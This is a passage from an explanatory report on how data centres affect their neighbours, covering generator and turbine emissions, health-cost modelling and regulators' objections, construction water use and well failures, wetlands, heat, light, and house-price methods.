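Diesel generators will remain after construction ends. State permits allow Amazon more than 700 at its two campuses in the county, including over 300 in Canton, and Amazon has applied for more than 100 others. The permitted generators could together produce almost 2,000 megawatts. Each may run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and similar purposes, and for unlimited hours in an emergency.

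Amazon estimates in its applications that the Canton generators could emit over 240 tons of NOx a year. That is about nine times what the Nissan car factory in Canton emits, and more than double what a power station in the next county emits. Emissions from data centres in Virginia suggest that the actual figure will be far lower. In 2023, they emitted 7% of what their permits allowed, and at that rate the Canton generators would emit about 17 tons a year, less than the car factory.

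However, short bursts of heavy pollution may not show up in annual totals. Patrick Anderson, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, argued that running so many engines together for even a couple of hours would push pollution above national air-quality standards. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Three hundred engines of Canton's size at full power, each emitting the 6.4 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour that federal rules allow a typical backup engine, would release about 5.5 metric tons an hour. If a light wind of 3 metres a second mixed this through a layer of air one kilometre wide and 300 metres deep, the NOx concentration would be about 1,700 micrograms per cubic metre.

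Diesel engines emit most of their NOx as nitric oxide. Perhaps a tenth is nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which is more harmful, and ozone in the air converts some of the nitric oxide to NO2. The NO2 level downwind would therefore be at least about 170 micrograms per cubic metre, close to the hourly limit of 188 micrograms (100 parts per billion). Even if neighbours were exposed to levels above the limit for a few hours, a single outage could not violate the standard, which in effect disregards the seven worst days of each year.

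### Backup generators

The best evidence on how much generators run comes from Virginia, where data centres have about 8,000 of them, according to JLARC. The average site has permits for 54, though this varies widely with the number of buildings and the size of the engines. Operators typically test each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours once a year, a total of three to ten hours a year. Most operators reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years, and nearly all of these lasted one to five hours.

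Federal rules sort engines into tiers by how much they emit per hour of running. Nearly all of Virginia's data centres use Tier 2 engines, which may run only in emergencies and for maintenance. Tier 4 engines can emit up to 90% less NOx and particulate matter. Tier 2 engines can achieve the same reduction with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Only one Virginia data centre had Tier 4 engines in 2024.

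Operators object to the cost and complexity of the cleaner options, which would also reduce pollution less in tests than in a long outage. A catalyst has to heat up before it works, so a ten-minute test may end before it does much. Because testing emits most of the pollution in an ordinary year, catalysts would mainly protect a campus's neighbours during rare long outages.

The state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) also caps the total that each site may emit in a year. JLARC calculated that if every data centre in Northern Virginia reached its cap, they would emit over 9,000 tons of NOx, about half of what all sources in the region normally emit in a year. But a campus running all its generators would reach its cap within a few days. If data centres released the 9,000 tons over five days, they would emit 1,800 tons a day, 36 times the region's usual total of about 50 tons. JLARC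 considers an outage widespread enough to cause this rare, and the effect on air quality would depend on the weather.

Emissions are much lower in normal years, when generators produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's NOx and 0.1% or less of its carbon monoxide and particulate matter. Their NOx emissions more than doubled between 2015 and the 2024 study, but the region's air improved over the same period, mainly because cars became cleaner. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large operators, cites JLARC's finding in response to critics, as it did in Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026).

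Data centres that emit a small share of a region's pollution can still produce a large share of the pollution in one neighbourhood. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University mapped emissions from 138 data centres in Northern Virginia and compared them with gas-fired power stations. Damian Pitt, who helped lead the study, told VCU News that, judging by total annual pollution, it would be better to live next to a gas power station than next to a large group of data centres. The comparison depends heavily on whether it uses permitted emissions or actual emissions, which were about 14 times lower in 2023.

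### Measurements in Northern Virginia

JLARC noted that Virginia's permanent air monitors are too far apart to pick up local effects, and that DEQ had launched a three-year study to measure them. DEQ's *Data Center Air Monitoring Project* appears to be that study. DEQ places seven portable sensors among the data centres of Loudoun County and moves them from time to time. If the sensors detect high pollution, DEQ will send a mobile station with more accurate instruments.

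Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) reports average NO2 levels between 2.4 and 5.6 parts per billion from March to early August 2026. At every location, 98% of hours were below 20 parts per billion, compared with the limit of 100. Carbon monoxide was also far below its limits. On this evidence, ordinary testing and operation do not bring these gases close to their legal limits at the monitored sites.

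The PM2.5 results are harder to interpret because DEQ used the same sensor at two schools, moving it from Steuart Weller Elementary School to Sterling Middle School in June. It averaged 4.5 micrograms per cubic metre at Steuart Weller and 11.3 at Sterling, above the federal annual standard of 9.0. The Sterling average covers a shorter period that includes the Fourth of July fireworks and thick wildfire smoke from Minnesota and Canada. The standard also applies to three-year averages, and DEQ rightly declined to call the Sterling reading a violation. The difference between the schools is therefore not evidence for or against an effect from data centres.

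The sensors are less reliable for NO2, the main gas of interest near diesel engines, than for PM2.5. DEQ ran two of them in turn beside a certified monitor at a high school. They explained 73% and 84% of the variation in the monitor's PM2.5 readings, but only 49% and 17% for NO2. DEQ suggested that the sensors perform poorly when NO2 levels are low. They could probably detect a serious local problem, but they could easily miss a modest rise during a generator test. The results also cannot show what would happen if hundreds of engines ran at once.

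### On-site gas turbines

Gas turbines make air pollution from a data centre constant rather than occasional. At VA2, the Vantage data centre in Sterling, Virginia, eight turbines ran for a combined total of almost 48,000 hours in 2025, so on average five or six were running at any moment.

VA2 also has the best public record of what such a plant emits. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) sets its emissions in 2025 beside the limits in its permit:

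| Pollutant, tons in 2025 | Turbines | Diesel generators | Whole site | Permit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 27.0 | 17.7 | 44.7 | 95.0 |
| PM2.5 | 38.4 | 0.5 | 38.9 | 56.5 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 13.2 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Carbon monoxide | 13.3 | 7.0 | 20.3 | 41.8 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 10.8 | 1.3 | 12.1 | 42.9 |

Turbines were the main source of power, but the diesel generators, which unlike the turbines have no catalysts, produced 40% of the NOx. The turbines also emitted NOx at a higher rate without pollution controls, producing 7% of their NOx in only 637 hours, 1.3% of their running time.

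DEQ calculated these annual figures instead of measuring them. For NOx, it multiplied the highest hourly rate from a September 2024 test of the turbines by the hours they ran. It had no test result for PM2.5, so it used the highest rate the permit allows, and the true figure is probably lower. PM2.5 accounts for nearly all the estimated health damage, but it is also the pollutant with the weakest evidence from the site.

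### The xAI turbines at Southaven

xAI's plant at Southaven, Mississippi, which powers Colossus 2, is much larger. By February 2026 the company had installed at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts, according to a legal notice from the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. The turbines had no air permit, because the state classed them as temporary and mobile.

When the NAACP sued in April, it alleged that together they could emit over 1,700 tons of NOx a year, which would probably make the plant the largest industrial source in greater Memphis. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, put their potential PM2.5 emissions at up to 180 tons a year. Both figures are for turbines running at full power all year, so actual emissions would be lower whenever some stood idle. At full power, 1,700 tons a year from 495 megawatts is about 0.8 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour. VA2's permit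 allows each turbine about a ninth of that at full power, which suggests that Southaven's temporary turbines had much weaker controls.

In March Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines. They could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year, according to xAI's application, cited in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The draft permit capped NOx at 423 tons, according to AI Directory, a technology listings site, or about 10 tons per turbine, compared with 63 for each temporary one. If xAI replaces the temporary turbines as promised, the plant's maximum NOx emissions should fall by about three-quarters from the level in the April lawsuit.

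Neighbours will have both sets of turbines in the meantime. Our Tupelo reported that on 30 July the state allowed 13 temporary turbines to run past their original 12-month deadline, three of them for up to five months longer. The plant's opponents have also raised their estimate of its emissions to over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Growth in the number of turbines could explain most of the increase, since WPLN News counted 60 to 70 in August. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the court had refused to dismiss the case. The ruling allows the NAACP to try to prove its claims but does not confirm the figures.

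Even with an accurate emissions total, researchers would not know how much pollution people in Southaven breathe. Hot exhaust rises and can pass over the nearest houses before it reaches the ground miles away. NOx also takes time to form ozone, so the worst ozone is often well downwind of the source. To find the exposure at a particular home, researchers would need monitors near the plant or a model of how the exhaust spreads.

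### Putting a price on the health damage

*Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026) contains the most detailed published model of a single data centre, VA2. Cork and Dominici wrote it for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group critical of data-centre growth. Dominici also co-wrote the review of data-centre noise.

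They assumed that VA2 emitted every ton its permit allows. They then used a model called InMAP to estimate how the pollution would spread, including the particles that form when NOx and sulphur dioxide react in the air. In the model, annual average PM2.5 rose by 0.137 micrograms per cubic metre in the community of Sterling and by 0.034 across Loudoun County. To estimate the resulting illness and its monetary cost, they used COBRA, an EPA screening tool with its own, simpler air model. COBRA applies published relationships between PM2.5 and disease, and assigns a dollar value to each outcome.

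The result was 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths a year and $53 million to $99 million in damage. That is about $15 million per death, so the damage total depends almost entirely on the link between PM2.5 and mortality.

Most of the modelled exposure falls on people who live some distance from the site. About 54,700 people live in areas where PM2.5 rose by more than 0.1 micrograms, but over 2.5 million live where it rose by more than 0.01. Multiplying each rise by the number of people affected suggests that the worst-hit areas account for about a fifth or less of the total exposure. Fairfax County, which is next to Loudoun and has more people, accounts for 38%. People closest to the site face the largest increase in risk per person, but most of the predicted deaths would be among people who live farther away.

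### DEQ's objections

In an April 2026 rebuttal, DEQ correctly objected that VA2 emits much less than its permit allows. Cork and Dominici had described their estimate as an upper scenario and expected damage to scale with actual emissions. VA2 emitted 47% of its NOx limit and 69% of its PM2.5 limit in 2025, so the adjusted damage would be between $25 million and $68 million a year. Their model leaves out ammonia from the catalysts, which can form fine particles, so that part of the estimate may be too low.

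DEQ also objected to the air models. It found that, at one location near a planned power station in Chesterfield, InMAP predicted at least five times as much PM2.5 as the method regulators prefer. DEQ concluded that the estimated health costs were at least ten times too high. But the dollar figures came from COBRA's air model, for which DEQ had no such comparison. DEQ argued that COBRA is cruder than InMAP, but a cruder model could overestimate or underestimate. If COBRA also overestimated PM2.5 fivefold, the annual damage would be about $5 million to $14 million.

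The main disagreement is over whether PM2.5 does harm at levels that are already legal. The monitor in Loudoun averaged 6.4 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, below the standard of 9.0. DEQ pointed out that when EPA set that standard in 2024, it considered the benefits of a stricter one too uncertain. Cork and Dominici cite studies of more than 60 million older Americans that found higher death rates even below the federal limits. EPA's decision does not contradict those studies, because EPA also acknowledged that no particular level separates safe air from harmful air. The law requires EPA to protect health with an adequate margin of safety, but not to eliminate all risk. DEQ said it has no expertise in judging health studies. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that DEQ had addressed compliance, although the report was about health.

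Two of DEQ's other arguments are weak. It noted that PM2.5 in Loudoun fell after the turbines started in 2024, but it acknowledged that smoke from Canadian wildfires had raised the 2023 level. The annual average fell from 8.2 to 6.4 micrograms, a drop 13 times as large as the rise that Cork and Dominici predicted for Sterling, so the monitor could not have detected the turbines' effect. DEQ also pointed out that Loudoun is one of the healthiest counties in the country, but the county is also one of the richest, and the comparison cannot show whether its residents would be healthier without the turbines.

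Wittenberg (2026) reports in *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns* that internal emails later showed DEQ's director asking permit staff for their views as the agency hurried to find flaws in the study. The emails are a reason to check DEQ's arguments carefully, but its points about actual emissions and the test of InMAP hold regardless of its motives.

A study that the NAACP cites estimated the damage from Southaven's permanent turbines at $30 million to $44 million a year. This is less than the estimate for VA2, although Southaven's permit allows over four times as much NOx. VA2 is in the Washington suburbs, where far more people live downwind, and the studies may also have used different methods. These estimates give a sense of scale but are too uncertain to rank the plants.

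### Pollution from distant power stations

A data centre that buys its electricity from the grid also causes pollution where that electricity is generated. If a site drew 100 megawatts all year from gas-fired power stations, those stations would emit about 320 tons of NOx, based on Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's emission factor for gas burned without NOx controls. Testing 100 megawatts of uncontrolled diesel generators at the site for six and a half hours would emit about 11 tons, or about 3% of the combined NOx, even though diesel power produces about 45 times as much NOx per megawatt-hour as gas.

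That share would rise to about a quarter if the power stations were as clean as VA2's turbines, and fall if they burned coal. A national estimate of the health cost of data centres can therefore be large without implying much harm to people next door. This is less true of data centres with on-site turbines, because the whole year's generation happens beside them.

### Comparing the two phases

This comparison of construction with operation uses the 100-acre building site and VA2's 2025 emissions. Six months of earthworks with regular watering would produce 360 tons of dust. About 3% of the dust that vehicles raise on unpaved roads is PM2.5, and at that share the earthworks would produce about 11 tons of PM2.5. The range for machine exhaust assumes twenty machines working for a year, with engines ranging from the cleanest modern ones to ones without controls.

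| Source | NOx, tons a year | PM2.5, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Construction dust, 100 acres | none | 11 |
| Construction machines | 12–116 | 0.2–2 |
| Backup generators at VA2 | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| Gas turbines at VA2 | 27.0 | 38.4 |

These figures come from different sites, and the construction emissions are calculated from assumed acreage and machinery, so only the large differences are meaningful. For a data centre on grid power, construction pollutes the neighbours' air more than operation does, because the site's generators would take more than 20 years to emit as much PM2.5 as the earthworks. A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines would exceed the earthworks' PM2.5 emissions in less than four months of operation.

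## Water, land, heat and light

Building a data centre strains local water before the computers need cooling, because crews strip the soil, pump out groundwater and draw on the mains supply. Construction also changes the land in ways that will outlast the data centre.

### Runoff and wells in Newton County, Georgia

Plants slow rain and help it soak into the ground, so once crews clear a site, rain runs off faster and takes loose soil with it. Contractors put up fabric fences to catch the soil and dig ponds where it can settle, but fine clay can stay suspended for days and escape in a heavy storm. The Macon Melody's *Can construction cause sediment to settle in drinking water?* reports that construction can put sediment in drinking water from both utilities and private wells.

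The best-known complaint comes from Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live 1,000 feet from a Meta data centre in Newton County. Within months of construction starting in 2018, their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working, and within a year their taps had slowed to a trickle, according to Tan, in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*. Jeff Morris eventually traced the trouble to sediment. A reporter from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) saw jars of water from the couple's filter that ranged in colour from iced tea to used frying oil. The Morrises now fetch 55 gallons a day for their two horses.

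In 2026 the Morrises and three other families sued Meta and other defendants, alleging that tree clearing, blasting and excavation had disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells. Meta calls the lawsuit baseless. It says a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' properties. It also says the site takes all its water from a local utility.

The muddy water is well documented, but it is unclear what caused it. If Meta's study is right, mud is unlikely to have drifted from the site to the wells through the aquifer. Blasting could still be the cause, because it can shake loose sediment that is already in a well or in the cracks that feed it. Wells also silt up as their casings corrode. Tests from before 2018 would help settle the question, but official records are unlikely to exist because neither the Environmental Protection Agency nor Georgia regulates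 private wells.

### Pumping at New Carlisle, Indiana

Foundations need dry ground, so where the water table is high, contractors sink wells around the site and pump until the water level drops below the bottom of the excavation. The level also falls outside the site, by less with distance from the pumps.

Shallow wells fail first when the water table falls. Several near New Carlisle are drive-point wells, which are pipes with a perforated tip that the owner hammers into sand. Surface pumps usually draw the water up by suction, which works only to a depth of about 25 feet, so a fall of a few feet can be enough to cut off the supply.

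WVPE's *State investigates nearby well failures as Amazon, GM build* (2025) reported that wells and ponds were drying up near Amazon's campus and a battery plant that General Motors and Samsung were building. Amazon had been pumping out groundwater for months to dry its site but had not yet started drawing water for cooling, so any effect from its site came from construction. Ed and Yvette Van Lue, who had lived there for 61 years, began having trouble with their well in December 2024 and could not run a tap while washing a small load of laundry.

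The state's Department of Natural Resources received three complaints of failed household wells about a mile east of the town. It pointed to drought and shallow wells, and said groundwater levels were consistent with historic ones. A spokesperson told ABC57's *Silicon Prairie* that studies had found large withdrawals were not the cause, but the department did not share the studies with the station. Alan Hamlet, a hydrologist at the University of Notre Dame, blamed a combination of drought and pumping, because rainfall was only about 15% below normal. Ed Van Lue said the well had held steady through the severe droughts of 1988 and 2012.

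Pumping is therefore a plausible contributor, but neither side has published records of water levels between the pumps and the houses from before pumping began, which would settle the question. Normal regional levels would not rule out a sharp local drop.

The next stage could involve far more water. Amazon asked the county for permission to pump 35 million gallons a day for 546 days while it built more foundations, according to *Farmers worry Amazon's next site dewatering will flood ditch* (Parrott, 2026). The total would be 19 billion gallons, about nine times what all of Virginia's data centres used in 2023. The pumped water would go into a ditch that drains to the Kankakee River rather than evaporate, as it does in cooling. Farmers along the ditch feared floods, and in March 2026 the county drainage board postponed the request indefinitely at a meeting attended by at least 50 concerned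 residents.

### Unbilled water in Fayette County, Georgia

Construction also takes treated water from the mains. A cubic yard of concrete needs about 35 gallons, so the floor slab of the 761,000-square-foot building in Gray County, Texas, would take about half a million gallons. Dust control can use more than that within a week, because wetting 40 open acres with a tenth of an inch of water a day takes about 109,000 gallons.

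In May 2025 the water system in Fayette County billed the developer QTS $147,474 for more than 29 million gallons that it had used but not paid for. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) reports that the bill's accompanying letter described one connection as installed without the utility's knowledge. Vanessa Tigert, the utility's director, later said that staff might have known about it. The county administrator, Steve Rapson, told The Citizen (*Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy*) that staff had inspected the meter and wrongly believed that a new smart-meter system was reading it. QTS paid, and the utility did not fine it.

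The county failed to bill QTS for a large amount of water, but nobody has shown that QTS tried to hide its use. The published total for that water is also uncertain. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) lists a construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, and at that rate $147,474 would buy only about 23 million gallons. Either the utility charged less for some of the water or the total is too high.

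Residents of a nearby subdivision complained of low water pressure. The county says the project does not affect pressure, and that monitors it installed after the complaints have found no problem. Those monitors can't show what the pressure was before they were installed.

Rapson put QTS's monthly water bills at $35,000 to $38,000, which implies about 190,000 gallons a day, or roughly 1% of what the county produces. Besides concrete and dust control, the water goes to truck washing, irrigation, filling and testing the cooling systems, and toilets and kitchens for about 8,000 workers. At 10 gallons each, the workers would use 80,000 gallons a day.

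QTS says that each finished building will use only as much water as four households, because its cooling system recirculates water. A typical American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so the 13 planned buildings would need about 16,000 gallons a day. If QTS is right, construction is using about 12 times as much water as the finished campus will. Construction could continue for another three to five years.

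### Flushing the pipes in Cheyenne, Wyoming

During commissioning, contractors fill the cooling pipes with purified water, circulate it to pick up debris, then flush it out. At Meta's site in Cheyenne, a contractor sent 801,000 gallons of wastewater to the city's sewers, according to Milman (2026). In February 2026, routine tests found *Cupriavidus gilardii*, a rare bacterium, in the recycled water that the city uses for irrigation. The bacterium did not reach the drinking water. Infections are extremely rare but can be dangerous to people with weak immune systems.

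Cheyenne's utility drained and disinfected the whole recycled-water system and a pond. It used samples to trace the bacterium to the flushing operation (Wastewater Digest, *Cheyenne traces wastewater contamination to data center construction discharge*). Meta disputes the finding and has appealed the violation notice (Wyoming Public Media, *Meta appeals Board of Public Utilities Notice of Violation regarding bacterial contamination*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson said that a specialist hired by the general contractor had found no trace of the bacterium in its water (Rogelberg, *Wyoming officials say Meta's 715,000-square-foot data center is responsible*, 2026). If the specialist took those samples after the discharge, they can't show what had already entered the sewer.

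Meta describes flushing as a one-time process, but each new building on a campus needs it. The utility no longer accepts wastewater from flushing or from closed-loop cooling systems, which add chemicals to their water.

### How cooling uses water

How a cooling system gives its heat to the outdoor air determines how much water it uses.

In evaporative cooling, some of the warm water falling through a cooling tower evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest goes back into the building cooler than it came out. Evaporating a kilogram of water in summer takes about 2.43 megajoules. A kilowatt-hour of heat is 3.6 megajoules, so

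Litres evaporated per kilowatt-hour of heat = 3.6 / 2.43 ≈ 1.5

This is an upper figure, because some of the heat warms the air directly.

The minerals in the water do not evaporate, so the operator has to drain some of it before scale builds up and replace it with fresh water. If the operator lets the minerals reach C times their original concentration, the amount drained is

Wastewater = water evaporated / (C − 1)

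When C is 4, the tower evaporates 1.5 litres and drains 0.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat, so 75% of the 2 litres it takes in evaporates. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) puts the evaporated share at 70 to 90%, compared with an average of 12% for public water supplies. The drained water is four times as salty as the tap water and usually contains chemicals that prevent corrosion and kill microbes.

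A site giving off 100 megawatts of heat in this way would take in about 1.3 million gallons of water a day, evaporate 950,000 and send the rest to the sewer.

Dry cooling works like a car's radiator. Fans blow air over sealed coils, and no water evaporates. The coils can't get cooler than the air around them, so many sites also have to run chillers on hot days.

"Closed-loop" cooling usually means that the same fluid circulates between the chips and a heat exchanger for years. The heat can then leave the building through dry coils or an evaporative cooling tower, so the term alone does not establish how much water a site will use. WSB-TV describes Meta's Newton County data centre as a closed system, but it takes about 102,000 gallons a day, as much as 340 households use.

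Some sites use cooling water for only part of the year. Amazon's air-cooled New Carlisle campus uses it from April to September, according to the City of South Bend's *Amazon Data Services, Inc Industrial Discharge Permit*.

### How much water data centres use

The best data on actual water use come from Virginia, where JLARC collected figures from utilities for most of the state's data centres in 2023. Most buildings used no more than an average large office building, which uses 6.7 million gallons a year, and some used less than a household. Eleven used more than 50 million gallons each, including one that used 243 million. Those eleven must have used at least 743 million gallons in total, more than a third of the industry's 2.1 billion.

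The range may be so wide because the buildings differ in how much they rely on water for cooling. By the cooling-tower formula, at 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, 243 million gallons would remove about 52 megawatts of heat all year, a plausible load for one large building. The office-sized amount would remove only 1.4 megawatts, so most of the larger buildings must have removed their heat mainly without water.

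JLARC judged this level of use sustainable. Data centres accounted for less than 0.5% of the water withdrawn in Virginia, and more than a third of what they used was treated wastewater. Their share of drinking-water use ranged from 0.2% to 21% across the six utilities that JLARC reviewed.

For newer campuses, most of the public figures are promises or limits:

| Site | Gallons a day | What the figure is |
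|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 35,000,000 | Groundwater pumping that Amazon requested for construction |
| 100 MW of heat, cooling towers | 1,300,000 | Calculation, at full load |
| Virginia's largest user | 666,000 | Utility data for one building, averaged over 2023 |
| DeKalb, Illinois (Meta) | 200,000 | City's limit, which it checks with its own meter |
| Fayette County, Georgia (QTS) | 190,000 | Construction use, estimated from bills |
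| Newton County, Georgia (Meta) | 102,000 | Reported use |
| Yorkville, Illinois | 42,500 | Developer's projection |
| Fayette County when finished | 16,000 | Estimate from the developer's claim |

The developers of the 14-building Yorkville campus first expected it to use 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026). Their estimate fell to 310,000, rose to 350,000 and then dropped to 42,500 with an air-cooled, closed-loop design. The city will charge penalties if the site uses more than 71,400 gallons in a day. Sultana and Ahmed consider DeKalb's arrangement more trustworthy because the city reads the meter itself, although it does not publish the readings.

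### The hottest day

A water utility has to be able to supply everyone on the day of highest demand. For most customers, that day's use is 1.5 to 2.5 times the average. For data centres it is 6 to more than 30 times, according to Akinade and colleagues, because some use evaporative cooling only in hot weather, when other customers' demand also rises.

Comparing a data centre's annual water use with an office building's can therefore mislead. An office building that uses 6.7 million gallons a year averages about 18,000 a day and might need 46,000 on its busiest day. A data centre with the same annual total and a daily peak 30 times its average would need 550,000 gallons on its busiest day.

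Akinade and colleagues compared peak water demand for evaporative cooling at ten American data centres with the most water each local utility could deliver in a day. Demand ranged from 0.2 to 134% of that capacity. At 134%, a utility could not meet the data centre's peak demand even if it cut off all its other customers. In Lebanon, Indiana, expanding the water system enough to supply a Meta campus in full is expected to take six years.

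Rivers vary even more than utilities in how much water they can supply. Taking 14 million litres (3.7 million gallons) a day would use 0.05% of the water available from the Missouri River in a drought, but 104% of the water available from Arizona's Salt River.

Newton County could face a water deficit by 2030, and its water rates were due to rise 33% over two years, according to the NZ Herald version of Tan's story. Meta uses only about 2% of the county's water, so its existing site can't be the main cause. Further data centres could add to the problem, especially if their demand peaks in summer.

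### Saving water with dry cooling

Dry cooling nearly eliminates this problem, but it needs more fans and usually more electricity. Removing one megawatt of heat by warming air 10°C takes about 83 cubic metres of air a second, and moving it adds to the fan noise. The extra electricity use is greatest in hot, dry places. On a 38°C day with 20% humidity, evaporation could in theory cool water to about 21°C, while a dry coil can't cool it below 38°C. Some newer AI chips can run on coolant at 40°C or more, which reduces the extra electricity use.

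Generating the extra electricity also uses water, though usually somewhere else. Akinade and colleagues warn of a loop in which water shortages push operators towards less efficient cooling, which in turn increases power stations' water use, but this loop is probably weak. A power station with cooling towers typically evaporates 1 to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. If dry cooling needs an extra 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of heat, generating that electricity would evaporate 0.2 to 0.5 litres, while the data centre would save 1.5 litres.

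The bigger drawback of air cooling is the extra load it puts on the grid on the hottest afternoons. It eases pressure on the neighbours' water supply but exposes them to more noise and, if the site runs on its own gas turbines, more exhaust. Neighbours may still prefer it where water is scarce. Google redesigned a planned data centre in Uruguay to use air cooling after the country's worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to the 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day the centre was expected to need.

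### Changes to the land

Dust and pumping end with construction, but some effects last as long as the data centre or longer. The clearest example is the extra runoff from roofs and paving. An inch of rain on 100 acres is 2.7 million gallons. Woodland might shed 15% of that, or about 400,000 gallons, whereas roofs and asphalt shed about 95%, or 2.6 million. Ponds on the site can release the water slowly and protect homes downstream, if the owner keeps them clear of silt.

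Wetlands store floodwater, filter it and feed streams in dry spells. Developers who fill one often have to restore or create another, but that may be miles away and do nothing for flooding near the site. Indiana has several recent cases:

- At New Carlisle, a contractor damaged almost an acre of marsh in 2024 without permission and, according to the state, without Amazon's knowledge (WVPE's *Amazon looking to resubmit IDEM application after contractor's unauthorized wetland impact* (2025) has the details). The state ordered Amazon to stop work in its waters until it had a permit.
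- Amazon's new application for the campus affects two wetlands, three named ditches and three streams that feed one of them, according to the state's environmental regulator, IDEM (2026).
- In September 2026 the regulator allowed the developer Hatchworks to fill 2.13 acres of protected wetland for three more buildings, as Templeton (2026), in *IDEM approves data center request to fill in wetlands*, reported.

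According to *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits* (Gerber, 2026), five data-centre sites in Indiana have wetlands, streams or ponds that would have required a federal permit before a 2023 Supreme Court ruling. The sites now need only the state's approval.

Farmland and views are also hard to restore. Crews strip the topsoil and compact the soil beneath, so a field used for a data centre campus is unlikely to become farmland again. The Morrises bought their house opposite a forest in 2016. Most of the trees are now gone, and a data centre stands across from their driveway.

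Little of this is unique to data centres. A distribution warehouse of the same size would pave as much ground and block the same view, and JLARC notes that the rules protecting natural resources apply to data centres as they do to other commercial and industrial developments. Data centres differ in scale. The campus in Fayette County covers 615 acres, and the one in Yorkville about 1,000.

### Heat

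Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. A campus drawing 1,000 megawatts on 1,000 acres would therefore give off about 247 watts per square metre. That is more than the roughly 170 watts per square metre that land in the American Midwest receives from the sun, averaged over the year, including nights.

Neighbours would feel much less than this suggests, because hot air rises and the wind dilutes it. If a light wind of 3 metres a second mixed all the heat through a layer of air 2 kilometres wide and 300 metres deep, the air downwind would be about 0.5°C warmer. On a calm night, with a wind of 1 metre a second and the heat trapped in the lowest 100 metres, the rise would be about 4°C. That is close to a worst case, since much of the hot air would escape upwards. A 100-megawatt site would cause a tenth of the warming. Cooling towers would warm the air less, because most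 of the heat leaves as water vapour, but they would make it more humid.

Akinade and colleagues mention warming only as a potential effect on nearby communities. It is difficult to measure. Satellites can record ground temperature before and after a data centre opens, but they measure surfaces, not the air that people feel. A dark roof in the sun is also hotter than the field it replaced, even if the building is empty, so researchers comparing satellite readings can mistake the effect of the building for the effect of the computers.

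To separate the computers' heat from the warming caused by the building itself, researchers could compare data centres with warehouses of a similar size, or look for a further rise in temperature when the computers start. Thermometers upwind and downwind of a site would be better still, particularly at night, when the sun isn't heating the roof.

### Light

Construction crews need floodlights to work after dark, and finished sites keep lights on for security. The families suing Meta in Newton County say that its bright white lights are visible from their homes at night and hide the stars.

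The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gives no light measurements, but a rough calculation shows the complaint is plausible. A hundred unshielded lamps of 20,000 lumens each, shining equally in all directions, would cast about 1.7 lux on a house 1,000 feet away. A full moon gives at most about 0.3 lux. White light also brightens the sky more than orange light does, because it contains a lot of blue, which clean air scatters about three times as strongly as orange.

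Light is much easier to control than a low hum. It travels in straight lines, so a hood over the lamp or a row of evergreens can block it. Operators can also fit dimmer, warmer lamps, or motion sensors that leave the site dark most of the night. In a June 2025 letter, Meta apologised to the Morrises and set out steps to dim and screen its lights. The families' 2026 lawsuit still lists "excessive evening light intrusion" among their complaints.

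## What house prices show about local costs

A household beside a data centre may have to live with a hum, dust, a failing well and floodlights. These harms are measured in different units, so there is no obvious way to add them up. House prices can reflect their combined effect in dollars. If two houses are identical except that one is next to a data centre, most buyers will choose the other unless the first is cheaper. The discount needed to sell the first house is an estimate of how much worse its location has become.

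Buyers also take the future into account. Suppose a buyer would pay $1,000 a year to avoid a nuisance, and discounts future costs at 5% a year. A permanent nuisance would lower the price by $20,000, and 18 months of construction by only about $1,450. Construction would have to be about 14 times as unpleasant as the finished plant to lower the price as much. Ten years of construction, as on some large campuses, would lower it by about $7,900. House prices should therefore mostly reflect the effects of operation, although owners who have to sell during construction may find buyers less patient than this calculation assumes.

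### Two ways to measure the effect

The simpler method is to compare homes at different distances. Researchers collect thousands of sales and fit an equation that splits each price into parts for floor area, age, plot size, neighbourhood and distance to the nearest data centre. Economists call this hedonic pricing. *Living next to the cloud* (van Tilburg, 2021), a Dutch master's thesis, traces it to a 1974 paper by Sherwin Rosen.

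Comparing house prices near data centres with prices elsewhere can mislead because developers don't choose sites at random. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Is There a Data Center Effect on Real Estate*, the median home is worth $174,500 in American counties without data centres and $431,750 in counties with ten or more. Most of that gap arose because developers tend to build near big cities, where homes were already expensive. Within a county, the comparison can instead make data centres seem to lower prices, because many sites are beside airports and motorways, where homes were already cheap. A statistical model of house prices can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

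The other method, difference-in-differences, compares price changes:

Effect = change in price near the site − change in price farther away

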